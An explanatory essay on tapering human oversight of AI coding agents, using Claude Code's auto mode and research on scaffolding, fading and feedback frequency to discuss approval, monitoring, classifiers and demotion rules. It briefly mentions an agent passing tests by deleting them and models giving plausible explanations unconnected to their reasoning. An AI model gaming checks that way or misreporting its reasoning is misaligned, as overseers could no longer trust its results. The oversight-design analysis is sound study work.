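# Planning how human oversight should be reduced as AI systems grow more capable

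## What it means to reduce guidance and oversight in steps

Reducing oversight in steps means checking an AI system's work less as the system gives people reason to, rather than checking everything forever or stopping all at once. In a simple case, a software team uses a coding agent, an AI system that edits files and runs commands to finish a programming task. The team can have a person approve each action before the agent takes it, but must eventually decide whether to stop requiring approval.

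Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that, from August 14, 2026, new sessions of the company's coding agent on several paid plans would stop asking the user to approve each action. An automated classifier, a program that sorts proposed actions into safe and risky, would check them instead. The company's reason was that approval seemed to have become a habit, since users approved 97% of the requests to run an individual command but rejected 39% of the agent's plans. However, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of commands if 97% were harmless, and Anthropic grants that most of the requests were probably routine. Users did spend nearly all of this effort approving commands, but only a test with known bad commands can show whether they would have rejected harmful ones.

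Teachers, parents and licensing bodies have made similar decisions about human learners for much longer, and much of the research on reducing supervision is about people. Whether this research applies to a coding agent depends on what the supervision did.

### Oversight, autonomy and capability

Oversight means people checking, correcting or being able to stop what an AI system does, before, during or after it acts. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, use the word more narrowly. They call the whole activity supervision and divide it into control and oversight. Control is operational, happens before or during the action and aims to prevent failures. Oversight is a matter of policy or happens afterwards, and often aims to detect and correct failures. The broad sense is more useful here because a plan for reducing oversight has to cover both. The distinction still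 matters, because a team that replaces approvals with a weekly review has moved from preventing failures to detecting them.

Autonomy is the range of actions that someone has permitted a system to take without a person's approval. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), however, repeats an OECD definition of autonomy as an agent's *ability* to operate without human intervention, which suggests that a system gains autonomy by becoming more capable. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues instead that autonomy is a design decision. A developer can require a very capable agent to consult the user before every step, or let a weak one run unattended on a simple job. The essay defines five levels of autonomy by the user's role, which changes from operator at the lowest level to collaborator, consultant, approver and, at the highest, observer.

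Capability is what a system can do at its best. It is separate from how reliably the system does it and whether the system pursues what people intend. An agent that fixes a difficult bug in three attempts out of ten is capable of fixing it but unreliable. An agent that makes a failing test suite pass by deleting the tests may be very capable, but it is not doing what people intended.

### Scaffolding and fading

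The vocabulary for withdrawing help in steps comes from research on small children. Wood, Bruner and Ross (1976), in *The role of tutoring in problem solving*, described how a tutor helped children to build a wooden pyramid puzzle. They called the process scaffolding: temporary help that lets a learner do a task "beyond his unassisted efforts". Theirs was a descriptive paper based on a single tutor, as Hendrick, in *We Need to Talk About Scaffolding*, points out, so it named the idea without testing it. (Wood and others did test one rule for adjusting help in 1978; according to Utrecht University's *Different conclusions after replication of famous education research*, researchers who repeated that experiment found no effect.)

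*Scaffolding in teacher-student interaction* (2010), a review of a decade of later work, identifies three features that distinguish scaffolding from help in general. The help fits what the learner can do at that moment (researchers call this contingency), it fades over time, and responsibility for the task passes to the learner.

All of them appear in an episode with two six-year-olds that Wood (2021) describes in *The Why?*, the text of a 2002 keynote address. An adult asked whether the children's coins came to 18 pence. The boy counted the ten-pence coin as one, got to 14 and said no. The girl picked up the coin, told him it was ten, and counted on slowly through the pennies to 18. Then she stopped, and the boy counted from ten to 18 himself. The next day the researchers gave him a range of similar problems to do alone and found that he had mastered the idea. They had deliberately chosen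 children on the verge of understanding the idea, so the episode illustrates scaffolding but isn't evidence of how often it succeeds.

Fading is the gradual withdrawal of guidance from a learner. In *The Social and Technological Dimensions of Scaffolding and Related Theoretical Concepts*, Pea (2004) credits the term to a 1989 text by Collins, Brown and Newman, who described a master craftsman gradually doing less as the apprentice learned the skill. Pea treats fading as part of the definition of scaffolding. He calls permanent support distributed intelligence, in which the person and the support accomplish the task together and nobody expects the person to manage alone.

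The corresponding word for AI systems is tapering, which means gradually reducing oversight. Having two words is useful because fading refers to reducing help and tapering to reducing checks, and help and checks do not always go together.

### The three jobs of supervision

A driving instructor with a second brake pedal teaches the learner through her comments and uses the pedal to keep the learner's mistakes from hurting anyone. She also finds out how good the learner has become by noticing how seldom she has to use it.

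When a team removes oversight all at once, the loss of information is the easiest loss to overlook, because nothing has to go wrong that day. If the team switches off approvals and puts nothing in their place, it no longer has rejected commands to count, so it has worse evidence than before for its next decision, including whether to switch approvals back on.

A supervisor can withdraw help while continuing to monitor. Martin, Dornfeld Tissenbaum and colleagues (2018), in *Fading distributed scaffolds*, followed two science teachers whose students used the same printed journal. Its prompts faded on a fixed schedule, from ready-made responses to choose from in early experiments to more open questions in later ones. One teacher kept checking what her students understood and added help where they needed it, and their work stayed at a high level throughout. The other did not adapt his help as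 the prompts faded, and his students' performance fell significantly. The comparison is only suggestive, since two teachers differ in many other ways. But it distinguishes withdrawing help from ending monitoring, and a plan that treats them as one step gives up more oversight than it needs to.

With human learners, protecting and finding out can also get in each other's way. Wood lists "self-inhibition" among the hard parts of tutoring: the tutor has to hold back long enough for the learner to show whether he can do the task. A tutor who steps in at the first wobble gets a correct puzzle and never learns whether the child would have managed. For a coding agent the conflict is milder. The agent writes out its command before running it, so a reviewer can block the command and still see what the agent was about to do. (Whether the agent would have noticed and repaired its own mistake stays unknown.)

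The larger difference is that most AI systems in use don't learn from correction alone, because their weights, the numbers that they acquire in training and that determine how they respond, are fixed. A reviewer who rejects a bad command should expect to see it again unless somebody writes the correction into the agent's instructions or stored notes, or the developer trains a later version on such corrections. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) counts corrective feedback among the purposes of human involvement and expects people to intervene less as agents behave more consistently. This describes systems in which corrections reach the model or its instructions. Many deployments have no way to pass corrections on, so reviewers there teach the agent little.

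One of the best arguments for reducing a human learner's guidance is that people need practice on their own. That argument has little force for a deployed model. Expertise reversal, the finding that guidance which helps beginners can hinder more advanced learners, is also a weak reason to reduce oversight, because a model with fixed weights does not lose skill when someone supervises it. The reasons to reduce oversight mostly concern the people who provide it. Approvals take their time, delay the work, and probably make them less attentive.

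### Forms of oversight, from close to loose

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) argues that "human in the loop" covers too many arrangements to count as a single safeguard. An overseer sees different things in each. The main forms, from closest to most distant, are approving each action, approving plans, monitoring with the power to interrupt, auditing samples of finished work, and reviewing incidents afterward.

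Approving each action lets a person stop an error before it has any effect, provided they notice it. But *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that approving every action becomes impossible for people when the chains of actions are long. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), people approve mechanically if they get too many requests, but if they get too few, the request arrives after an irreversible step, and nobody yet knows the right number. One compromise is to require approval only for risky actions. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026), which deals with AI systems that act through physical machines, lists this "approval-on-escalation" as a separate mode.

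Approving a plan replaces dozens of decisions with one. People seem to give that decision more thought, judging by the 39% rejection rate at Anthropic, though some of those users may just have wanted something different. But a plan lacks detail. Someone who agrees to "clean up the old test data" has not seen the command that will do it, so they cannot catch a wrong folder name in it.

In monitoring, a person watches the agent as it runs and can halt it. Developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) did this by observing the agent's reasoning and pausing or stopping it partway. Monitoring works only to the extent that the person understands what they are watching. Manheim and Homewood think this understanding is often limited for code, because even the people who build a complex system frequently do not understand what a change to it will do.

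When people audit only a sample of an AI system's outputs, they no longer try to catch every error. *Soei* (2026) proposes grading coding agents on five levels. At the lowest level, a person applies every change. At the fourth, the person only checks samples, and at the top, the person sets policy and reviews the audit. Someone who reads one output in twenty, chosen at random, gets a fair idea of how often the agent errs but misses about nineteen in twenty errors.

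Review after incidents, which starts once something has visibly gone wrong, may be enough for work that people can undo. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that it is not enough on its own for actions such as payments, emails to outsiders or changes to a live database, where the irreversible result would leave an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

Limits that people set beforehand have no obvious place in this order, because no person acts when they take effect. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) treats these limits as a form of human oversight, distinct from live monitoring and periodic audit. They are usually used alongside the other forms of oversight. In auto mode, a program took over the approval step, but people still decide which rules it enforces.

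### The four choices in a plan

A plan for reducing oversight in steps has to specify what triggers a reduction, how quickly reductions happen, how much oversight must remain, and when to restore oversight. A team that leaves one of these out still ends up with an answer that nobody chose.

The trigger is the event that permits a reduction in oversight: a date, a measured result, or the learner's own request. For users of Claude Code it was a date, which the company set after tests showed that the classifier did at least as well as people clicking through the requests. Those were the vendor's tests of its own product, and a team with unusual systems would want figures from its own work. The *Singapore Consensus* recommends that developers use measured results, relaxing approval requirements based on an agent's demonstrated performance. Those results must cover the task the agent will be permitted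 to do. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) warns that evidence of competent analysis is not evidence for autonomous execution, so an agent that has diagnosed a hundred faults correctly has not yet shown that it can repair them safely. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026), one of several proposals for tiers of autonomy with promotion rules, requires a person to authorise each promotion, even if the agent requests it. Nearly all promotions also require evidence that the agent is competent at the particular skill.

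Pace is how much oversight a team removes at each step and how quickly the steps follow one another. Instead of going from approving everything to approving nothing in one step, a team could first stop requiring approval for commands that only read files, some weeks later for edits to a private copy, and later still for changes to shared code. Small steps limit how far an error can spread before anyone notices it, while the team learns how often errors occur. The usual reason for going slowly with people is that when a coach withdraws all support at once, the behaviour it sustained often stops too, according to *Self-directed coaching* (Mohiyeddini, 2026), a conceptual paper without data of its own. That reason does not apply to a model with fixed weights, which behaves much the same after approvals stop as it did before.

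The floor is the least oversight that remains however well the system performs. In auto mode, the classifier is designed never to approve certain actions, such as sending a company's secrets to an outside address, so a user who wants one must leave auto mode or run the command by hand. Anthropic also still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Sometimes the law sets the floor. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people be able to oversee, intervene in and interrupt a high-risk system, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* argues that a consent screen at the start of the work does not meet that requirement. Mohiyeddini describes something like a floor in human development, holding that a coach always keeps some functions because people cannot see their own blind spots.

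Restoring oversight needs its own conditions, and most proposals make it easier than removing it. *Soei* automatically reduces an agent's autonomy when its measured results fall below a threshold, for instance after a model upgrade. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* allows demotion to be faster than promotion and adds a cool-down period so that an agent is not repeatedly promoted and demoted. This asymmetry makes sense where errors do serious damage, because a team can lose a database by returning to approvals too late but only some hours by returning unnecessarily. Claude Code goes back from auto mode to manual approval after the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session. Harmful commands that the classifier mistakes for safe ones don't count toward these limits, so a team that relied on the limits alone would stay in auto mode.

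## Experiments on when and how fast to withdraw instruction

The rule that returns Claude Code to manual approval after repeated blocks resembles contingent tutoring, in which a tutor gives more help after a failure and less after a success. In 1978 David Wood, Heather Wood and David Middleton taught three- and four-year-olds to build the pyramid puzzle in four ways. With some children the tutor followed the contingent rule, moving between general encouragement, specific hints and full demonstration according to how the child's last attempt had gone. With others she only explained in words, only demonstrated, or alternated between the two. Afterwards the children who had received contingent help could do more of the puzzle alone than the rest.

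This experiment is weak evidence by itself, since the later replication found no effect. Wood still held in his 2002 address that learners' chances of later managing tasks that had been beyond them depended on how contingent their tutoring was. When researchers only observe tutors, the causation can also run the other way, because a child who learns quickly makes fewer puzzling mistakes and is easier to help well.

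The rule is also hard for people to follow. Some of the six-year-olds in Wood's coin-counting study knew how to do the task but could not fit their help to what their partner was doing. Wood also draws on the philosopher George Herbert Mead's argument that telling someone to do something creates an urge to do it oneself. If Mead is right, tutors will tend to help too much. A computer program has no such urge and applies the same rule to every student, so it is better for testing when help should stop.

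### Why the same guidance can help one learner and hinder another

Contingent tutoring assumes that both too much and too little help do harm. The main evidence for this comes from research on expertise reversal. Much of it uses worked examples, which are problems shown with full solutions for the learner to study before solving any alone.

Kalyuga (2007), in *Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction*, explains the reversal by the limits of working memory, which can hold and process only a small amount of new information at a time. Knowledge in long-term memory eases this limit because it lets people treat many details as a single familiar unit. Beginners lack these units. Without guidance, such as a worked example, they have to try one thing after another, which takes up capacity they would otherwise use for learning.

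A detailed solution supplies knowledge that a beginner lacks. An advanced learner already has a method, so she has to compare the solution with what she knows, which uses additional working memory. Kalyuga's ideal for intermediate learners is that they rely on their own knowledge for the familiar parts of a task and on guidance for the unfamiliar parts.

Kalyuga uses "expert" to mean someone who performs fluently in one specific class of tasks, which is much narrower than being a professional. Even a preschool child can be an expert at certain paper-folding tasks. Experts can typically skip intermediate steps and still get the answer. A teacher should therefore withdraw guidance skill by skill, because the same student may be an expert at one kind of problem and a novice at another.

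A 2025 meta-analysis by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod estimated the size of the reversal. It pooled 60 studies with 176 effect sizes and almost 6,000 participants, according to Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn’t Fit All*. Learners with little prior knowledge did better with high support than with low support (d = 0.505), while learners with much prior knowledge did worse (d = -0.428). If scores follow a bell curve, the average novice with high support would outscore about 69% of novices with low support, but the average advanced learner with high support would outscore only about 33% of advanced learners with low support.

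The effect was strongest in higher education and weaker in languages and the humanities, and there are few studies of primary schools. The evidence therefore applies more directly to an engineering course than to a reading lesson for seven-year-olds.

The two averages don't show the level of knowledge at which extra support stops helping and starts to hurt. If the effect fell in a straight line between the two groups, it would reach zero a little past halfway. But a teacher can't convert that point into a test score, because researchers set the cutoff between novices and advanced learners at different levels. Learning and the Brain notes that prior knowledge and support both lie on a continuum, so the teacher still has to judge how much structure a particular class needs.

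*The expertise reversal effect concerning instructional explanations* (2012) describes an experiment with 93 students in which the researchers created "experts" by giving some students a better introductory text on statistics, with added examples and illustrations. Hardly anyone would call these students experts outside the experiment. But the method has the advantage that chance decided who got the better text, whereas in most of this research the advanced learners may also be abler or more confident than the novices. The researchers found the reversal on transfer problems, which require students to use what they learned in a new way, but not on the retention test.

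The mechanism is also somewhat uncertain. Besides working memory, Tetzlaff and colleagues consider motivation as an explanation, because a teacher's support makes a beginner feel more competent but may take away an advanced learner's sense of autonomy. Kalyuga allows that overload may also discourage learners and so strengthen the effect. Both explanations predict the same pattern of test scores, so researchers cannot tell them apart from the scores alone.

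Too much guidance lowers a student's own results, so a teacher can in principle test students to find the point where more guidance starts to hurt. The team overseeing a deployed model can't find a similar point by testing the model, because extra checking doesn't make its results worse.

### The circuit experiment: three speeds of withdrawal

A teacher who accepts expertise reversal still has to decide how quickly to move from worked examples to unaided problems. *Learner Achievement and Attitudes under Different Paces of Transitioning* (Reisslein, Sullivan and Reisslein, 2007) compared three speeds among 235 engineering freshmen learning to analyse simple electrical circuits on a computer.

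Each problem asked for the total resistance of components wired in parallel and had three steps. Suppose a 6-volt battery feeds a 16-ohm speaker and an 8-ohm speaker. The student first divides the voltage by each resistance to get the currents, 0.375 and 0.75 amperes. The student then adds the currents to get 1.125 amperes, and finally divides 6 volts by this total to get a resistance of about 5.3 ohms.

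The researchers removed the worked steps one at a time, starting with the last, a method called backward fading. A student was given the currents and their sum and did only the final division, then did the addition too in a later problem, and eventually solved the whole problem. After each attempt, the program either confirmed the answer or showed the correct one with an explanation. The table shows how many of the three steps students had to solve themselves in each problem.

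| Schedule | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Steps solved unaided | Steps shown worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | – | – | – | – | 12 | 0 |
| Fast | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | – | – | 12 | 6 |
| Slow | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 12 | 12 |

Every student attempted 12 steps, so nobody could do better just from having practised more. A week earlier, the students had taken a 12-point test of what they already knew. The researchers put those who scored 4 or less in a low-knowledge group and those who scored 10 or more in a high-knowledge group, then randomly assigned the students in each group to the schedules.

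After the practice, students solved four problems of the same structure with new numbers and cover stories. Their average scores, out of 19, were:

| Prior knowledge | Students | Slow | Fast | Immediate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 58 | 17.00 | 13.80 | 13.68 |
| High | 66 | 16.91 | 18.86 | 18.64 |

In both groups, scores on the slow schedule differed statistically significantly from scores on each of the other two. Low-knowledge students scored about three quarters of a within-group standard deviation higher with slow fading than with fast fading, and high-knowledge students scored lower by about the same amount. With slow fading, the low-knowledge students reached the level of the high-knowledge students, partly because the slow schedule held the high-knowledge students back.

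The remaining 111 students, nearly half of the sample, had medium knowledge. They averaged 17.33 and did about equally well on every schedule. The crossover must lie somewhere in their range of knowledge scores, 5 to 9 on a 12-point test, but the experiment doesn't locate it more exactly. Reisslein and colleagues leave finding good cut-off points to future research.

The scores also have a narrower meaning than their label suggests. The researchers call them retention scores, but students took the test in the same session, after a lesson that lasted about 15 minutes on average. They show what students could do without help straight away. Nobody tested what was left a week later. On transfer problems the pattern leaned the same way, but the differences were too small to rule out chance. (The statistics experiment with manufactured experts had it the other way round, with a reversal on transfer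 and none on retention, so neither measure shows the effect reliably.)

The schedules differed in the number of worked steps as well as in speed. Every student solved 12 steps alone, but students also saw 12 worked steps on the slow schedule, six on the fast one and none on the immediate one. Those on the slow schedule studied two complete examples before trying any steps themselves. The low-knowledge students may therefore have benefited from the extra examples rather than the slower pace.

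One comparison in the results supports this suspicion. The fast schedule was also gradual, yet low-knowledge students on it scored 13.80, practically the same as the 13.68 of those who went straight to full problems. Gradual withdrawal by itself seems not to have helped them. These results therefore don't support tapering an AI system's oversight in small steps, though there are other good reasons to do so, such as limiting damage while evidence comes in.

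The students' practice gave little warning of any of this. They solved 62% of the practice steps correctly, with no significant difference between schedules or even between knowledge groups. The researchers suggest that feedback evened things out afterwards, since a student who got a step wrong could still learn from the correction. Someone choosing a schedule by practice results alone would have had no reason to prefer one. (Experiments on how often to give feedback in motor learning raise the same problem.)

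The students' own opinions were also a poor guide. In the low-knowledge group, 42% of those who went straight to full problems said the pace was too fast. Among high-knowledge students on the slow schedule, 22% called it too slow. These complaints were consistent with the results, but most students on a schedule that suited their group badly did not complain. A plan that adjusts help only when learners ask would have missed them.

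The survey also slightly favours the working-memory explanation for why high-knowledge students did worse with slow fading. If boredom were the cause, they would probably have thought less of the lesson when it moved slowly, but the researchers found no significant effect of pace on students' attitudes, alone or in combination with prior knowledge. However, a quarter of an hour may be too short for students to become really bored, and nobody measured working memory directly.

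For ordinary classrooms, Reisslein and colleagues recommend a pre-test, followed by slow fading for students with low scores, fast fading for those with middling scores, and an immediate start on independent work for those with the highest scores. Because this plan relies on a single measurement taken before the lesson, the schedule doesn't change if a student learns faster or slower than her score suggested.

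### Fading by schedule or by results

Adaptive fading measures learners at every step instead of only once. Reisslein, Reisslein and Seeling (2006) tested it with 65 high-school freshmen who knew nothing about circuits beforehand. Whatever their results, about half followed the slow schedule used again in the 2007 experiment. For the others, the program set how much to show in each problem based on their results on the previous one.

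Under the adaptive rule, the first problem was fully worked, and the student had to solve the last step of the second. If she got it right, she had to solve two steps in the third problem, and if she got both right, all three in the fourth. If she made a mistake, the next problem showed the missed step and every step before it worked out. A student who got the addition wrong, for example, would next see the currents and their sum and have only the final division to do. Both groups had a 20-minute limit and saw at most eight problems.

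On problems like those in the lesson, students with adaptive fading scored about 95 out of 100 and those on the fixed schedule about 87. Nearly all of this difference came from students with lower school grades, who scored 95 with adaptive fading and 77 on the fixed schedule. Students with higher grades did equally well either way. Reisslein and colleagues point out that many scores were close to the maximum, so the test had little room to show a benefit for the stronger students.

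Transfer scores averaged 20 with adaptive fading and 7 with fixed fading. One transfer problem gave students the resistances of two light bulbs and the current through one of them, and asked for the total current. They needed the same law as before but had to work out the voltage first. Despite the higher average with adaptive fading, most students in both groups could not do this.

Extra study time does not explain the advantage. Students with adaptive fading spent almost two minutes less on practice and saw fewer worked steps (9.6 on average, against 12), while attempting about the same number themselves. The fixed schedule was also a reasonable baseline, since slow fading was the best of the three speeds for beginners in the 2007 experiment.

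It is less clear which part of the rule was responsible for the result. Unlike a fixed schedule, the rule let successful students move ahead sooner, held others back until they had succeeded, and restored help after a mistake. Finding out whether restoring help matters most would require testing a version that removes help but never restores it.

Ron Salden and colleagues compared adaptive and fixed fading in a geometry program that already gave students feedback and hints. *Measuring Learning Progress via Self-Explanations versus Problem Solving* (Otieno, Schwonke and colleagues, 2011) re-analysed their laboratory experiment, which had 57 German students in three groups: one solved every problem, one had worked examples that faded on a fixed schedule, and one had examples that faded according to each student's results. Students with adaptive fading scored higher than the others immediately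 afterwards (d = 0.49) and a week later (d = 0.59).

The delayed test makes this experiment valuable, but the 0.59 figure compares adaptive fading with the two other groups combined, one of which had no worked examples. Salden and colleagues found that fixed fading came out between problem solving and adaptive fading, so the advantage of adaptive over fixed fading was presumably smaller than 0.59. The immediate result is also weaker than it looks, because the test statistic that Otieno and colleagues give for it passes the usual significance threshold only if one assumes in advance that adaptive fading cannot do worse.

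Salden and colleagues also compared the same three conditions with 51 students in a Pennsylvania high school. In *Does learning from worked-out examples improve tutored problem solving?*, the project's own list of its studies, Renkl, Schwonke and colleagues report that adaptive fading had a large advantage over ordinary problem solving on the delayed test (d = 0.96), but this result is based on about 22 students. They list no separate result for adaptive against fixed fading in that classroom, so the 2006 circuit experiment is still the cleanest comparison of the two triggers, although it had no delayed test.

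When the geometry program displayed the numerical answers, students produced none that it could mark. Instead, they had to name the principle behind each answer, either by typing it or by picking it from a list. For example, if two angles add up to 90 degrees and one is 60, the other is 30, and the principle is complementary angles. The program faded the examples according to whether students named the right principles.

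Otieno and colleagues checked whether this was a sensible choice. Across all 57 students, those who gave more wrong reasons during practice did worse on the test a week later, with correlations of -0.41 for problems like those in the lesson and -0.49 for less familiar ones. For wrong numerical answers, the correlations were only -0.16 and -0.12, too weak to distinguish from chance. A pre-test on the same geometry did not improve the prediction once the researchers accounted for wrong reasons and mathematics grades. The comparison between wrong reasons and wrong numerical answers is somewhat unfair, though, because the program filled in some of the numerical answers for many students, which gave them fewer chances to get one wrong.

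A correct reason from an AI system gives reviewers weaker evidence than a correct reason from a student, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation that had no part in how it reached its answer.

The logic of adaptive fading carries over to AI systems more easily, and the rules that promote AI agents based on demonstrated competence follow it. But the circuit program had two advantages that most overseers lack. It had the right answer to every step, so it never withdrew help because it had missed a mistake. A wrong answer also did no harm, so the program could let the student try one more step to see what happened.

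The second advantage allowed a very lenient rule. A student who got three steps in a row right, one in the second problem and two in the third, received no help on the fourth. Someone who gets each step right 80% of the time would pass that test about half the time. This does no harm in a lesson, because the program brings back the worked steps after the next mistake. But if an agent can delete a customer's files, a single mistake may cause the damage that the plan was supposed to prevent, so the trigger for reducing oversight has to require far more evidence.

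### Why a synthesis of 144 studies found no difference

Brian Belland and his colleagues have pooled studies three times to see whether adaptive fading works better than fixed fading, and their answer changed as they added studies.

*A Preliminary Meta-analysis On the Influence of Scaffolding Characteristics* (Belland, Walker and colleagues, 2014) covered 35 studies, with 97 outcomes, of computer-based scaffolding in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Such scaffolding includes prompts, hints, examples and similar help from software. It had an average effect of 0.44, and support that changed with the student's performance had a significantly larger effect than support that faded on a fixed schedule. Belland and colleagues expected these estimates to be fairly accurate already, with margins of error that would shrink as they added studies.

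In the team's next analysis, *A pilot meta-analysis of computer-based scaffolding in STEM education* (2015), students learned more when support did not fade at all than when it faded on a fixed schedule. Whether support faded accounted for 30% of the variation in results. The researchers hoped to steer designers away from fixed fading.

*Synthesizing Results From Empirical Research on Computer-Based Scaffolding in STEM Education* (2017) reported the full analysis, which covered 144 studies and 333 outcomes. The average effect was 0.46, almost the same as in 2014. But the full analysis did not reproduce the earlier findings about fading. It made no significant difference whether the support changed during the lesson, or whether a schedule, the student's performance or the student's own choice governed the change.

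There are too few cases to conclude that it doesn't matter how a teacher withdraws help, and this is only the plainest of several reasons for caution. Of the 333 outcomes, 12 came from support that only faded, 43 came from software that could both remove help and add it, and 216 came from support that never changed. Only about 13 outcomes came from changes on a fixed schedule. With so few cases, a real difference could easily have failed to reach significance, or a false one could easily have appeared in an early sample and vanished later.

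The synthesis also tests fading less directly than the 2006 circuit experiment, in which the researchers gave students from one school the same lesson and varied only the rule for withdrawing help. In the synthesis, each effect size compares students who had some form of software support with students who had none, and the researchers then compared these effects across studies. One study might have tested fading prompts with adults and another constant hints with twelve-year-olds. The team found larger effects among adults and on tests of principles. Because studies were not randomly assigned to subjects and age groups, a benefit of fading could stay hidden if the studies that used it happened to have younger students or different tests.

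The kind of help also differed. The synthesis covers help with open-ended problems, such as building an argument or planning an investigation. A circuit problem has three steps in a fixed order, each with one right answer, so it is very easy to measure progress and remove exactly one piece of help. Adaptive fading may plausibly work there but do little for a student writing an argument about power plants, because software can't judge as easily whether she still needs the prompts.

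Another reason is that opposite effects can cancel in an average. In the 2007 circuit experiment, low-knowledge students scored 3.2 points higher with slow fading than with fast, and high-knowledge students scored about two points lower. The simple average of the two groups was 16.96 for slow fading and 16.33 for fast, a difference of 0.6 points. Reisslein and colleagues found no significant effect of pace across all students. Someone who saw only that result would have concluded that pace was irrelevant, although it mattered a good deal to more than half of the students.

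Flaws in the synthesis explain only part of the disagreement. Single experiments probably make adaptive fading look better than it is, because they are small, and small experiments tend to reach significance only when chance has exaggerated the effect. In their pilot analysis, Belland's team found smaller effects in studies with no threats to internal validity (obvious flaws in the comparison) than in studies with two.

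The geometry project is a useful reminder of the results that people seldom cite. Renkl and colleagues list four studies, with between 45 and 104 students each, in which adding worked examples to the program made no overall difference to what students knew afterwards. (In one of them, students reached the same level in less time.) The students without examples already had hints and feedback from the program, which left less for the examples to add. Anyone who quotes the d of 0.96 from the Pennsylvania classroom should know about these four as well.

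Adaptive fading probably has a modest advantage where learners differ a lot and software can mark each step reliably. The evidence against a single pace for everyone is stronger, since it comes from both a randomised experiment and the 60 studies on expertise reversal. There is much less evidence that any particular schedule or cut-off would work in another subject.

Averages can also mislead a team that stops requiring approval for an agent's actions and then watches its overall error rate. Suppose the agent does 1,000 tasks a month, 50 of them changes to a live system, and while people approve its actions it makes errors in 1% of tasks of either kind. If the error rate on live changes rises to 10% once approvals stop and nothing else changes, the overall rate rises only from 1% to 1.45%. The team could easily mistake that for noise, even though errors in the live system have risen from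 about one every two months to about five a month.

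## Experiments on whether supported practice predicts unsupported performance

The 1% error rate in that example reflects both the agent's mistakes and how many of them reviewers catch. If the agent makes a mistake in 5% of its tasks and reviewers catch four out of five, 1% of the finished work is wrong. The same is true if the agent makes a mistake in 1% of its tasks and reviewers catch none. The team can't distinguish these cases from the error rate alone, but removing the reviewers would raise it to 5% in the first case and leave it at 1% in the second.

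A human learner's practice score is ambiguous in the same way, so researchers who study how people learn movements divide their experiments into two phases. In the acquisition phase, people practise with help. *More Feedback Is Better than Less* (Fujii, Lulic and Chen, 2016) explains that performance in this phase mixes what people have learned with the temporary effect of the help. In the retention phase, people do the task without help, either shortly afterwards (immediate retention) or the next day or later (delayed retention).

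Performance can drop between the supported and unsupported phases even if the support did no harm. Someone who adds up long columns of numbers with a calculator will be slower without it, even if her mental arithmetic is as good as ever. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González et al., 2026) distinguishes the loss of a useful tool from a change in the person who used it. To detect a change in the person, researchers need a comparison group that practised without the tool.

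### The guidance hypothesis

In 1984 Salmoni, Schmidt and Walter proposed that constant feedback harms learning. Their guidance hypothesis concerns augmented feedback, which comes from an outside source, such as a coach's remark that a putt stopped 30 centimetres short. Learners also get inherent feedback from what they see and feel as they move. According to the hypothesis, people who get augmented feedback after every attempt come to rely on it and neglect their own senses. They do well in practice because the feedback helps them correct their errors, but they get worse when it stops. It may also lead them to change a movement that was already nearly right.

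The hypothesis therefore predicts a reversal, in which constant feedback gives the better scores in practice and the worse ones at retention. Marschall, Bund and Wiemeyer, in *Does Frequent Augmented Feedback Really Degrade Learning?*, describe a golf-putting experiment from 1995 that fits. Learners who heard how far off they were after every putt did best in practice. Those who heard it only when they missed the distance by more than 10% did best in both retention tests. (They still got some information from the other putts, because silence meant that the putt was close enough.)

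In *Effects of physical guidance and knowledge of results on motor learning*, Winstein, Pohl and Lewthwaite (1994) varied both the type and the frequency of help people received while they practised moving to a target. Some had physical guidance, which steers the movement itself, and others had knowledge of results, which is information about how an attempt turned out. Within each group, some people got help at a high frequency and others on a faded schedule.

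The group that received frequent physical guidance did worst at retention, and both high-frequency groups were the least accurate on a transfer test. Physical guidance seems to have been the more harmful kind of help, presumably because learners whose movements are always steered make few errors and so get little practice in correcting them.

Marschall and colleagues list only 20 participants for the comparison they took from this experiment. They give the effect of reduced frequency as -1.20 during practice and 0.82 at retention. The hypothesis predicts this reversal, but with 20 people the margin of error around 0.82 is about 0.9 in either direction.

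### Does less feedback teach more?

The pooled evidence for the reversal is poor, although textbooks present it as a basic principle of motor learning. Marschall and colleagues combined 40 studies and found no general reversal. It appeared only with certain laboratory tasks, with extensive practice, and when people were adjusting one feature of a movement they had already mastered, such as its speed. They concluded, more modestly, that a coach need not comment on every attempt, because commenting less often did no harm.

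*Meta-analysis of reduced relative feedback frequency effect on motor learning and performance* (McKay, Hussien and colleagues, 2021) pooled 61 papers with 2,228 participants. Reducing feedback had no significant effect on performance during practice or at either retention test, and the effect did not change significantly across these three points. The analysis also suggested that most of the studies had far too few participants to detect a realistic effect.

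The preregistered analysis *Meta-analysis of reduced feedback frequency experiments fails to detect significant change* found 74 suitable articles but could calculate effects for only 37 studies, because most of the articles lacked the necessary data. Reduced feedback had an average effect of 0.21 at delayed retention and 0.06 at immediate retention. The direction of this difference agrees with the hypothesis, but a difference this size could easily arise by chance (p = .47).

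These 37 studies averaged 31 participants each. An experiment comparing two groups needs about 360 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.21. So less frequent feedback may well have a small benefit, but these experiments, run over four decades, were too small to establish it or rule it out.

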